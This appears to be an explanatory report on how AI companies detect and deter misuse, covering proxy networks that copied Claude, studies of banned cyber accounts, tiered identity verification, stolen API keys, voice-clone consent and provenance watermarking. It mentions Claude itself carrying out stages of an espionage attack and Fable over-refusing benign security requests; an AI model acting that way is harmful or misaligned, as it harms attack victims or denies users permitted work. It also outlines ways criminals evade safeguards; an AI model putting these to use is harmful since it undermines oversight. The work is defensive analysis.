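A limit on each account's use might have caught many of Alibaba's accounts, but six requests a day is less than many ordinary customers send. Moonshot's requests would also have looked ordinary because, according to Anthropic, many came from real customers who believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training.

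To find these campaigns, Anthropic looks for irregular account data that suggests a proxy network, then tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. It also runs classifiers that detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Alibaba, for example, added the same instruction to every request in its copying system, a pattern that is easier to recognise across thousands of requests than in one.

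However, companies can share a network, which makes attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who assumed each network served one company would have blamed the wrong company for some of the traffic. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its attributions rest largely on records that only it holds.

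### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Anthropic's largest published study of banned accounts found that the number of attack methods a user tries is a poor guide to which cases investigators should examine first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail on record to classify what the users had done.

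The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account. They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The score adds these parts; multiplying them would have given zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

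The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The tasks users gave the model were more informative. The 54 users who used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone in the study.

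The user with the maximum score of 100 ran a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. That user used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. The difference was that Claude carried out many stages of the attack itself and chose what to do next. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked this user alongside much less dangerous ones.

These results don't show how to distinguish attackers from honest users, because the study covered only users Anthropic had already banned. The risk score is also Anthropic's own judgement and partly measures how much the model helped, so a user who relied heavily on Claude would tend to score higher than an equally dangerous user who did not.

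The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that phishing fell 8.6% and searches for accounts inside compromised systems rose 8.9%.

### What the cases leave out

The companies choose which cases to publish, and undetected operations do not appear in their reports. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports how common fake dating services are, or whether most influence operations fail.

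No one can calculate recall either, because no one knows how many operations went undetected. A company that found nine operations would have 90% recall if it missed one and 9% if it missed 91, but its nine published cases would read the same. The outside tips suggest that Anthropic's own detection had missed, or not yet reached, at least two operations, but they don't show how many others nobody reported. Case reports don't provide a false positive rate either, because they describe confirmed misuse and leave out the honest users whom investigators suspected and cleared.

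Counts of banned accounts have a similar weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria can change. A rise in bans may therefore mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. A company with few bans may have little misuse or may be doing little to detect it.

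Outside evidence supports some cases. The FBI issued a public warning about a scam that OpenAI also investigated, in which fake law firms offered to recover fraud victims' money for a fee. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people involved in the Central African radio operation. Outsiders can also check that a tweet or website exists, but they usually cannot confirm that a particular model wrote it, because only the company has the conversation.

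## Verifying who is making the request

Investigators usually try to identify the people behind a group of accounts after misuse has begun, but a company that checks identities can do so beforehand. If every account required a different passport and a matching face, a fraud ring with forty accounts would need forty people or forty convincing forgeries.

Checking identity can reduce the share of approved users who mean harm, although it does not prove intent. Suppose again that 100 people send an identical request for help with an attack, and three of them mean harm. The company helps only those who can show that they work in security. If 80 of the 97 honest users and one of the three criminals pass, the criminal is 1 of 81 approved users, or about 1.2%, instead of 3%. The company has turned away two criminals and 17 honest users without judging the request. It also has a name for everyone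 it approved, which makes a ban harder to escape.

### What each check establishes

The first four checks below are ordered from the weakest evidence about the user to the strongest. A hardware key is instead meant to stop anyone but the person who passed the other checks from using the account.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment card | Someone can receive messages at the number or charge the card | Who that person is, and whether the card is stolen |
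| Government ID with a live selfie | The person at the camera matches the photo on the document | What they plan to do, and who will use the account later |
| Verified organisation | A registered organisation exists and the applicant can act for it | What each employee does with the access |
| Vetted professional purpose | The applicant has a record of legitimate work in the field | Whether the next task is legitimate |
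| Hardware security key | The person logging in holds a device registered to the account | Who is holding it |

Phone numbers and payment cards are easy to replace. The users in Iran whom Anthropic linked to propaganda organizations had foreign phone numbers, and the networks that copied Claude opened some of their accounts with stolen payment details.

A government ID is harder to replace. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described a check that some users had to pass to use certain capabilities or as part of routine account checks. The user showed a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera, and might also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, ran the check, which typically took under five minutes.

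The selfie makes a stolen document less useful, but a person who passes the check can still give the account to someone else. The studio behind the fake dating apps already paid real people to appear on video calls, so it could have paid them to show their passports. Because Anthropic asks only some users for ID, a romance scammer who asks only for friendly messages might never face the check.

Criminals also attack identity checks directly. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated the whole sign-up process on exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity check, and stored the verified accounts for later use. The same criminal also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks with their own documents and faces, then took over their verified sessions.

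A hardware security key is a small device that helps prevent such takeovers. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The signature works only for the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing it can reuse. But the key cannot protect a session that malware steals after login, and the key's owner can lend it to someone else.

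### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine several of these checks in trusted access programmes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company replaced it with three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
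| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

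An individual who applies for Defense Access proves their identity, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has certain security controls. On a Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, including people whose work Anthropic has not reviewed.

Anthropic also asks applicants for Red Team Access for evidence of professional work. An established testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without these credentials needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says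 a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

The programme gives much better evidence of who is doing the work than of whether the work is authorised. Companies and governments with their own testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. This is a promise about future work, because applicants cannot show permission for tests that nobody has ordered yet. A qualified tester who later attacks a system without permission would have passed the same review.

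Anthropic therefore keeps some restrictions for everyone in the programme. It prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), extortion, election interference and physical damage, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. By default, it also stores participants' conversations to monitor them for misuse. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so most Bedrock customers cannot take part.

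### One model under different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the clearest example of a company deciding what to allow based on the customer instead of the content. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is limited to approved customers. Anthropic charges the same for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer cannot get the looser safeguards by paying more.

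Suppose three people each ask for a working exploit for a real flaw in their own company's server, and the model could write the same code for all three. The first uses Fable, whose classifiers block exploit writing. The second has Defense Access and can use Mythos to confirm that the flaw is real, but that tier doesn't cover developing exploits. The third has Red Team Access, which covers the request.

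Anthropic reached this arrangement in stages. In April 2026 it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with dual-use cybersecurity work blocked. The October tiers then opened Mythos to a much wider group of vetted users.

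In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised to fix this through trusted access. Biomedical research organisations can now apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift the biology safeguards, so a penetration tester cannot use that approval to get help with a pathogen.

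### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why the company wanted to know more about its users. The request can come from an attacker or from a programmer who wants to fix the code, and restrictions meant for attackers had hindered programmers too. OpenAI continued to prohibit stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing, even for trusted users.

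The programme began with automated identity checks. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to go through further verification. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse security work less often. The programme is now called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that its current tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks, date from 10 August.

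What a user gets depends on both the tier and the model. In November 2026, OpenAI listed these combinations, among others:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
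| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI had planned to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to Daybreak Blue after an initial group of testers. By November it had not done so, but it said work was continuing. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A mistaken approval for Astra could therefore do more damage than one for a weaker model.

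Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. A passkey (a digital login credential) stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy to another device. Red is for approved organisations, which go through stronger verification. OpenAI may also ask them about their security expertise and planned work.

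Approval loosens the safeguards on only some of a user's requests. On newer models, the standard safeguards apply unless the user or their software switches Daybreak on for a request. Even users with Red access may get refusals when a request looks abusive or too ambiguous.

### Giving customers a result instead of the model

Vetting every nurse, shopkeeper and engineer who needs secure software would be impractical. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model. The company therefore also offers Mythos inside products that perform one defined task. A customer might receive suggested fixes but be unable to ask the model for an exploit.

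Anthropic's product Claude Security scans a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested repair that a person must approve. The customer can use Mythos for the scan but not elsewhere. But a list of flaws could help an attacker, so it still matters whether the customer owns the code.

Other companies can apply to build similar products on Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let end customers write prompts, because those customers would have nearly the same access as approved ones. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from passing their access on to customers, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that partner companies can now build the models into their own products and services. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards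 carry extra risks, and says it controls these risks through identity checks, account security, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on approved use.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

All these checks apply to the customer who signed up, so a thief can bypass them by using that customer's access. The easiest thing to steal is often an API key, a string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request. The service accepts requests from anyone who has the key.

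Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. Anthropic says they took every key from its customers' systems, not from its own. The criminals used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a French-speaking activist spent a month targeting European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys for AI access. The activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

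A stolen key also weakens monitoring. The activist's requests arrived mixed with those of each key's real owner, so the owner's ordinary activity helped hide the attack. If the company notices the misuse, the evidence points first to the victim of the theft.

Many thieves sell stolen keys instead of using them. They sell to brokers and unauthorised resellers, who switch to another stolen key when one runs out. The resellers' customers can also become victims. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

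More restricted models attract more determined thieves. The criminal who automated identity checks also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to that model without success, but did get keys for existing models from one company. Anthropic says other groups have tried to get restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. Every organisation that a company approves is therefore another possible route to the model, which may be one reason Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers.

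Both companies have tightened their rules on keys. Anthropic currently requires keys under Defense Access to expire within seven days. That limit might have cut three weeks of misuse to one if the thieves could not steal the next key. But some of the malware in Anthropic's report stays on the victim's computer and sends each new login to the thief. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys, and the two higher tiers already require customers of Anthropic's developer console to turn them off. Customers can instead use a system in which their software proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has customers register the network addresses that their API requests come from, so a thief with only the key cannot use it from somewhere else.

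### Honest users who fail or never qualify

In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity with a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries and Russia is not. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans.

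The cause is unknown. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article, and the company's policy on supported countries restricts where people can use Claude but does not mention citizenship. In a letter posted by one user in Georgia, Anthropic said that its automated systems had found many signals of a policy violation and that staff had confirmed them, but it did not name the violation. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check although China is also unsupported, which is evidence against a blanket ban on people from unsupported countries. These reports come from the users themselves, and people who passed without trouble had less reason to post.

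Anthropic's help page lists several reasons for a ban after verification, including repeated rule-breaking, being under 18 and opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal, but someone who doesn't know which rule they supposedly broke has little to put in the appeal. One of the Russian users said his appeal had failed.

Other people lack an accepted document. Anthropic's June 2026 rules exclude digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards, and scans or photocopies of accepted documents. A person whose passport is away for renewal may have no other accepted document. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain which check caused it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users, apologised, and told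 them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

Independent researchers can get some access, but neither company lets individuals apply for the most useful tier, which covers penetration testing and exploit development. A freelancer who finds flaws for rewards can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but would need to apply through an organisation for more. The hardware rules add a risk for individual OpenAI users, who may permanently lose their accounts if they lose every login method and recovery key.

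Organisations can also fail verification for reasons beyond their control. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an applicant's legal environment among the factors considered, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria make sense if the concern is where the capability might end up, but they can count against an honest security firm because of laws it cannot change.

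Anyone without approval has to use the public model, so the more that model blocks, the more they lose by being excluded. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, as SC Media reports. Anthropic had already conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It has since loosened them, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

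### Whether verification reduces misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI do not report a measured effect on misuse in their descriptions of their programmes. They also do not say how many applicants they have rejected, how many of those were honest, or how many approved users later broke the rules.

Anthropic's September report is weak evidence that vetting users prevents misuse. Apart from one case of copying, none of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos models. But Fable was open to everyone, so vetting cannot explain its absence from the cases. Strict filters might explain it, as might its short time on the market, since Fable came out only in June and the report's cases end in August. Mythos was available to few organisations during that period, and Anthropic had not yet introduced the three tiers. The report also includes only a selection of cases.

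Measuring the effect of these checks would be difficult even with the companies' internal records. Approved users differ from other users in their work, their security and their reasons for applying, so a lower rate of misuse among them would not show that the checks reduced misuse. Anthropic also stores and monitors their conversations, which could make it more likely to discover any misuse. A fairer test would introduce a check for some randomly chosen users before others, then compare confirmed misuse in the two groups under the same monitoring. The company would also have to count the honest users who gave up at the check and the misuse that moved to stolen accounts or other services.

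## Verifying the source of voices, images and published content

A customer who has passed an identity check can still upload a stranger's voice or photograph, so some source checks examine the material a user submits before the service generates anything from it. Others apply after publication, when a journalist or a worried relative wants to know whether a recording or picture came from an AI service.

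### Consent to clone a voice

Voice-cloning software can use a recording of someone speaking to read any text aloud in that person's voice. Scammers have used it to impersonate celebrities, politicians and relatives in distress, according to *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a summary of tests by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports.

The simplest consent check is a box that the user ticks to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. This gives the company a statement to hold against a user who lied, but no evidence about the speaker. A stronger check asks the speaker to record their consent:

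1. The service shows a statement, ideally with some randomly chosen words so that an old recording will not do, and the speaker reads it aloud.
2. Speech recognition software checks the words.
3. Another model turns the statement and the submitted sample into embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that are similar for similar voices.
4. The service allows cloning if the two lists are similar enough.

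A common measure of similarity for two lists *a* and *b* is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. If the sample gives (3, 4) and the statement gives (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96. A statement that gives (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have far more numbers. As with any classifier, the company has to choose a threshold, and lowering a strict one that rejects a speaker with a cold may let the speaker's brother pass.

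Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in early 2025. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that its researchers could "easily create" a clone from publicly available audio on four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo). Those four required only a ticked box or a similar declaration, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports found that users could easily get round it. Resemble AI also had somewhat better safeguards than the four, but they were not reliable. The test shows how weak the safeguards were, but not how many scammers used these services.

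Some of the companies have since taken steps to make cloned voices easier to trace. ElevenLabs now works with Google on its watermarking technology, SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists Resemble AI among the companies that have signed an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Neither step establishes that the person whose voice was cloned consented to it.

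Even perfectly accurate matching of the consent statement to the voice sample would leave some cases unresolved. Someone who has lost their voice to illness may want to clone it from old recordings but cannot read the statement aloud. An actor who agrees to a clone for an audiobook has not agreed to its use in a phone call to their bank. Because the check records consent only once, the company has to monitor later use to see whether the customer keeps to what the speaker agreed to.

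### Faces in videos and photographs

A service that makes talking videos of a person can run a similar check. It asks the person to record themselves live, perhaps while turning their head or reading out a code, and compares their face with the footage they want to use. A stolen photograph is less likely to pass this check, although a convincing deepfake still could.

Requiring people to record themselves before their likeness is used works best when a video shows one person who has time to take part. The check is harder to use in a photo editor, because forty people might have to record themselves before anyone could brighten a wedding photo. A service can reserve the check for risky edits, such as changing someone's clothes or making them appear to speak.

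### Matching known abuse images

No one can consent to sexual images on a child's behalf, so the service checks for such images by comparing each upload with perceptual hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images. It needs only the hashes, not copies of the illegal images.

One simple kind of perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares. It records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, giving a 64-digit fingerprint. Compressing or resizing the picture changes few of these digits, so the software counts how many differ between two fingerprints and treats a small number as a match.

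The limit on differences has to be strict because each upload is compared with a long list of fingerprints. Suppose the service accepts up to ten differences. If every digit were random, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. With a million fingerprints on the list, about 1 upload in 100 would match something by accident. Lowering the limit to five differences cuts this to about 1 in 2 million, but the service then misses copies that someone has altered more heavily. Accidental matches would be more common in practice because real photographs share patterns, such as a bright sky above darker ground. Longer fingerprints make accidental matches less likely.

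Matching misses newly made abuse images. It also misses ordinary photographs of clothed children, which a user might upload and ask a model to alter.

### What xAI changed in Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to edit the picture. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers had found the tool was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the British government told the regulator Ofcom to consider every option, including an effective ban.

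xAI first limited who could use the tool. On 9 January 2026, Grok began to tell people who tagged it that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. DW reports that the aim was to prevent abuse by anonymous users.

The limit did not cover every route to the tool. PiunikaWeb found that people without a subscription could still edit images in Grok's separate app and on its website. Journalists at *The Verge* found that Grok had stopped posting free images in its replies, but that any X user could still reach the editing tools and make sexualised pictures, according to Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026). Requiring payment on every route could have helped the company trace customers, but it would not have solved the more basic problem of verifying that the woman in a photograph had agreed to the edit.

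xAI then limited what the tool would produce. On 14 January, it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block applied to all X users, including subscribers. For new images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, xAI blocked users only in places where such images are illegal.

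A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports suggesting that people could still make the edits. Tests from the first day show that the announcement alone was poor evidence of protection, but they don't measure how well the block worked once xAI had finished introducing it.

The second change suits the harm better. When a user asks for an edit to an uploaded photograph, the service has the original, the request and the result, so it can detect that the edit removes someone's clothes, but not whether the person agreed. xAI avoided that question by refusing everyone, though this would also stop a swimwear shop from using the tool to edit pictures of its own models. For images made from a written description alone, the service also has to work out whether the person shown is real.

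### Three ways to trace a published item

Once a picture, recording or text is in circulation, a platform can search its own logs, look for a watermark or read a signed record attached to the file.

| Method | What is stored | What survives editing | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching logs | Copies or fingerprints of the service's outputs | Light changes, if the search allows for them | The company, unless it opens the search to others |
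| Watermark | A hidden pattern in the content itself | Often resizing, compression and screenshots | Anyone to whom the company offers a detector |
| Content Credentials | A signed record attached to the file | The record survives only if each program keeps it | Anyone with standard software |

Error rates for these methods are hard to compare. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet EU law on marking. Companies that sign the Code must measure how often their detectors make mistakes, on both altered and unaltered content. But the Code sets no maximum error rate. Companies may also use their own tests until recognised ones exist, so two companies could both report an error rate of 1% after testing with very different pictures.

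### Searching the logs

OpenAI used stored outputs to trace tweets from the Rybar network. A long word-for-word match with a stored output is strong evidence that the text passed through the service, but a short, common phrase such as "happy birthday" would match thousands of conversations. For pictures and sound, a company can store perceptual hashes instead of full copies.

A match does not show that the model composed the text. Someone may have written an article, asked a chatbot to correct the commas and published the result, and the company would still find the article among its outputs.

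Log searches also fail under zero data retention. The Code treats logs and fingerprints as an optional addition, and Bontcheva and colleagues do not consider them sufficient alone. Companies that use them under the Code must restrict them to outputs and let users control what is stored and for how long.

### Detecting a watermark

A watermark is part of the content, so it needs no separate record. In a picture, it can be a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people do not notice but a detector can find. In a recording, it is a pattern in the sound that people cannot hear.

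In text, the model hides a watermark in its choice of words, since there are no pixels to adjust. In one simple design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves before each choice, and the model favours one half. Someone with the key can later check for the watermark by counting the favoured tokens. SynthID uses a more elaborate rule for text but also relies on many small choices.

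Suppose 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text are favoured, compared with about 50% in ordinary writing. A watermarked text of 200 tokens would contain 130 favoured ones, a number that fewer than 1 in 50,000 ordinary texts of that length would reach by chance. A watermarked message of 40 tokens would contain only 26, and a detector that flagged every 40-token message with at least 26 would wrongly flag about 4% of ordinary ones.

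The Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes an exception for very short text. A tweet or a romance scammer's few friendly sentences would usually be shorter than that. Paraphrasing or translating a longer text weakens the pattern, because the new words come from the favoured half only by chance.

Images and audio give a detector more information to use. OpenAI adds SynthID watermarks to supported images and, since July 2026, to supported audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in October that the company was extending the work to text in the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that the image watermark is designed to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. This is a design goal, and measured detection rates after each kind of edit would be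 more informative.

The public can upload an image, audio file or PDF to OpenAI's checker, which looks for SynthID and Content Credentials. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) reports that Meta has released a research demo that helps people tell whether Meta AI made an image. For text, the EU Code lets companies restrict detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, because weak results could mislead other people.

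Someone checking a suspicious picture often doesn't know which company's detector to try. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers have to upload an image to each provider's system in turn. Shared technology helps a little, since Apple and NVIDIA are also among Google's SynthID partners. By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the Code must make their detectors work together. They can pass queries to the right detector, add a public signpost to the content that identifies which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use a comparable method.

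### Reading Content Credentials

Content Credentials follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. They are a record attached to a file, and can state which tool made it, when, and what later programs changed. The record is useful only if readers can tell that nobody has altered it, which the standard achieves with a digital signature:

1. The software computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
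2. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret key.
3. A checker computes the hash again and uses the signer's public key to test the signature.

A toy version of RSA, a common type of signature, might use the number 33, a secret key of 7 and a public key of 3. If the picture's hash is 4, the signer computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The checker computes 16^3 = 4,096 and also divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone has changed the picture and its hash is now 5, it no longer matches the 4 recovered from the signature. Real keys are so large that nobody is known to be able to work out the secret key from the public one.

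A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark detector's estimate if the signer has kept the key secret. An AI system that runs on a user's own computer may be unable to keep its key secret, and the Code makes an exception for such cases. The signature guarantees only that the signer made the record, so a dishonest signer could still put false information in it.

Content Credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI warns that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove them, and a screenshot creates a new file without them. OpenAI therefore puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in its images. The watermark may survive a screenshot, while the metadata can hold more detail. Plain text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata.

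### What a missing or valid mark tells a reader

Suppose 1,000 pictures about an earthquake are circulating, 400 of them made with AI, and half of those 400 carry a mark that a detector can read. The detector finds those 200, leaving 800 unmarked pictures, of which 200, or 25%, are AI-generated. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 40% to 25%, which is far from showing that it is real.

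A checker may find no mark in an AI-generated picture for several reasons. The open-weight model or service that made the picture may not have added one, someone may have removed it, or it may require another company's detector. OpenAI says its coverage varies by product, model, file type and creation date. When its checker finds no mark, it therefore reports only that it found no supported signal, not that a person made the file.

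A valid mark describes where content came from but does not establish whether it is true. An AI-generated diagram of an earthquake's fault line may be accurate, and a genuine photograph with valid Content Credentials from the camera may have a false caption that says it shows a different earthquake. A romance scammer can use real photographs stolen from someone else, which a detector for AI marks would not flag.

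Marks can also mislead when someone puts them on the wrong content. For example, someone might try to discredit a genuine photograph by copying an AI watermark onto it. Under the Code, companies test their marks against copying as well as removal, and check whether anyone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin.

Some forensic detectors look for traces of AI generation rather than a mark, so in principle they could help with unmarked pictures. But Bontcheva and colleagues judged that these tools were not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so the Code makes them optional.

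### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text these systems produce. Providers must also make detection possible, and under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), marking without a working detector does not comply.

The marks and detectors must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. In the guidelines, reliability means identifying AI content accurately under normal conditions, and robustness means doing so after ordinary edits or deliberate attacks. Companies may take cost and the state of the art into account, and do not have to use technology that isn't yet available.

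The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing, that leave the user's material substantially unchanged, or that are authorised by law for fighting crime. The guidelines also exclude source code, so a company need not mark programs that its model writes, including malware. People and organisations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

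The main dates run from June 2026 to February 2027:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission published the code of practice |
| 2 August 2026 | The marking duty began for newly released systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty extended to systems released before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for making watermark detectors work together |

The delay for older systems came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, attributes the February date to the same package.

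The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary. Companies can comply with the law in other ways, but signing the Code gives them a recognised route. For most images, audio and video, that route involves both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the Code's metadata requirements. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed.

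Companies that break the marking rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). But the shared technical standards were still unfinished when the marking duty began to apply to older systems on 2 December, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). So companies have to comply before they know exactly how regulators will judge some of their marks.

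The duty also does little to constrain a fraud ring that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. For openly licensed systems, signatories to the Code are asked only to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

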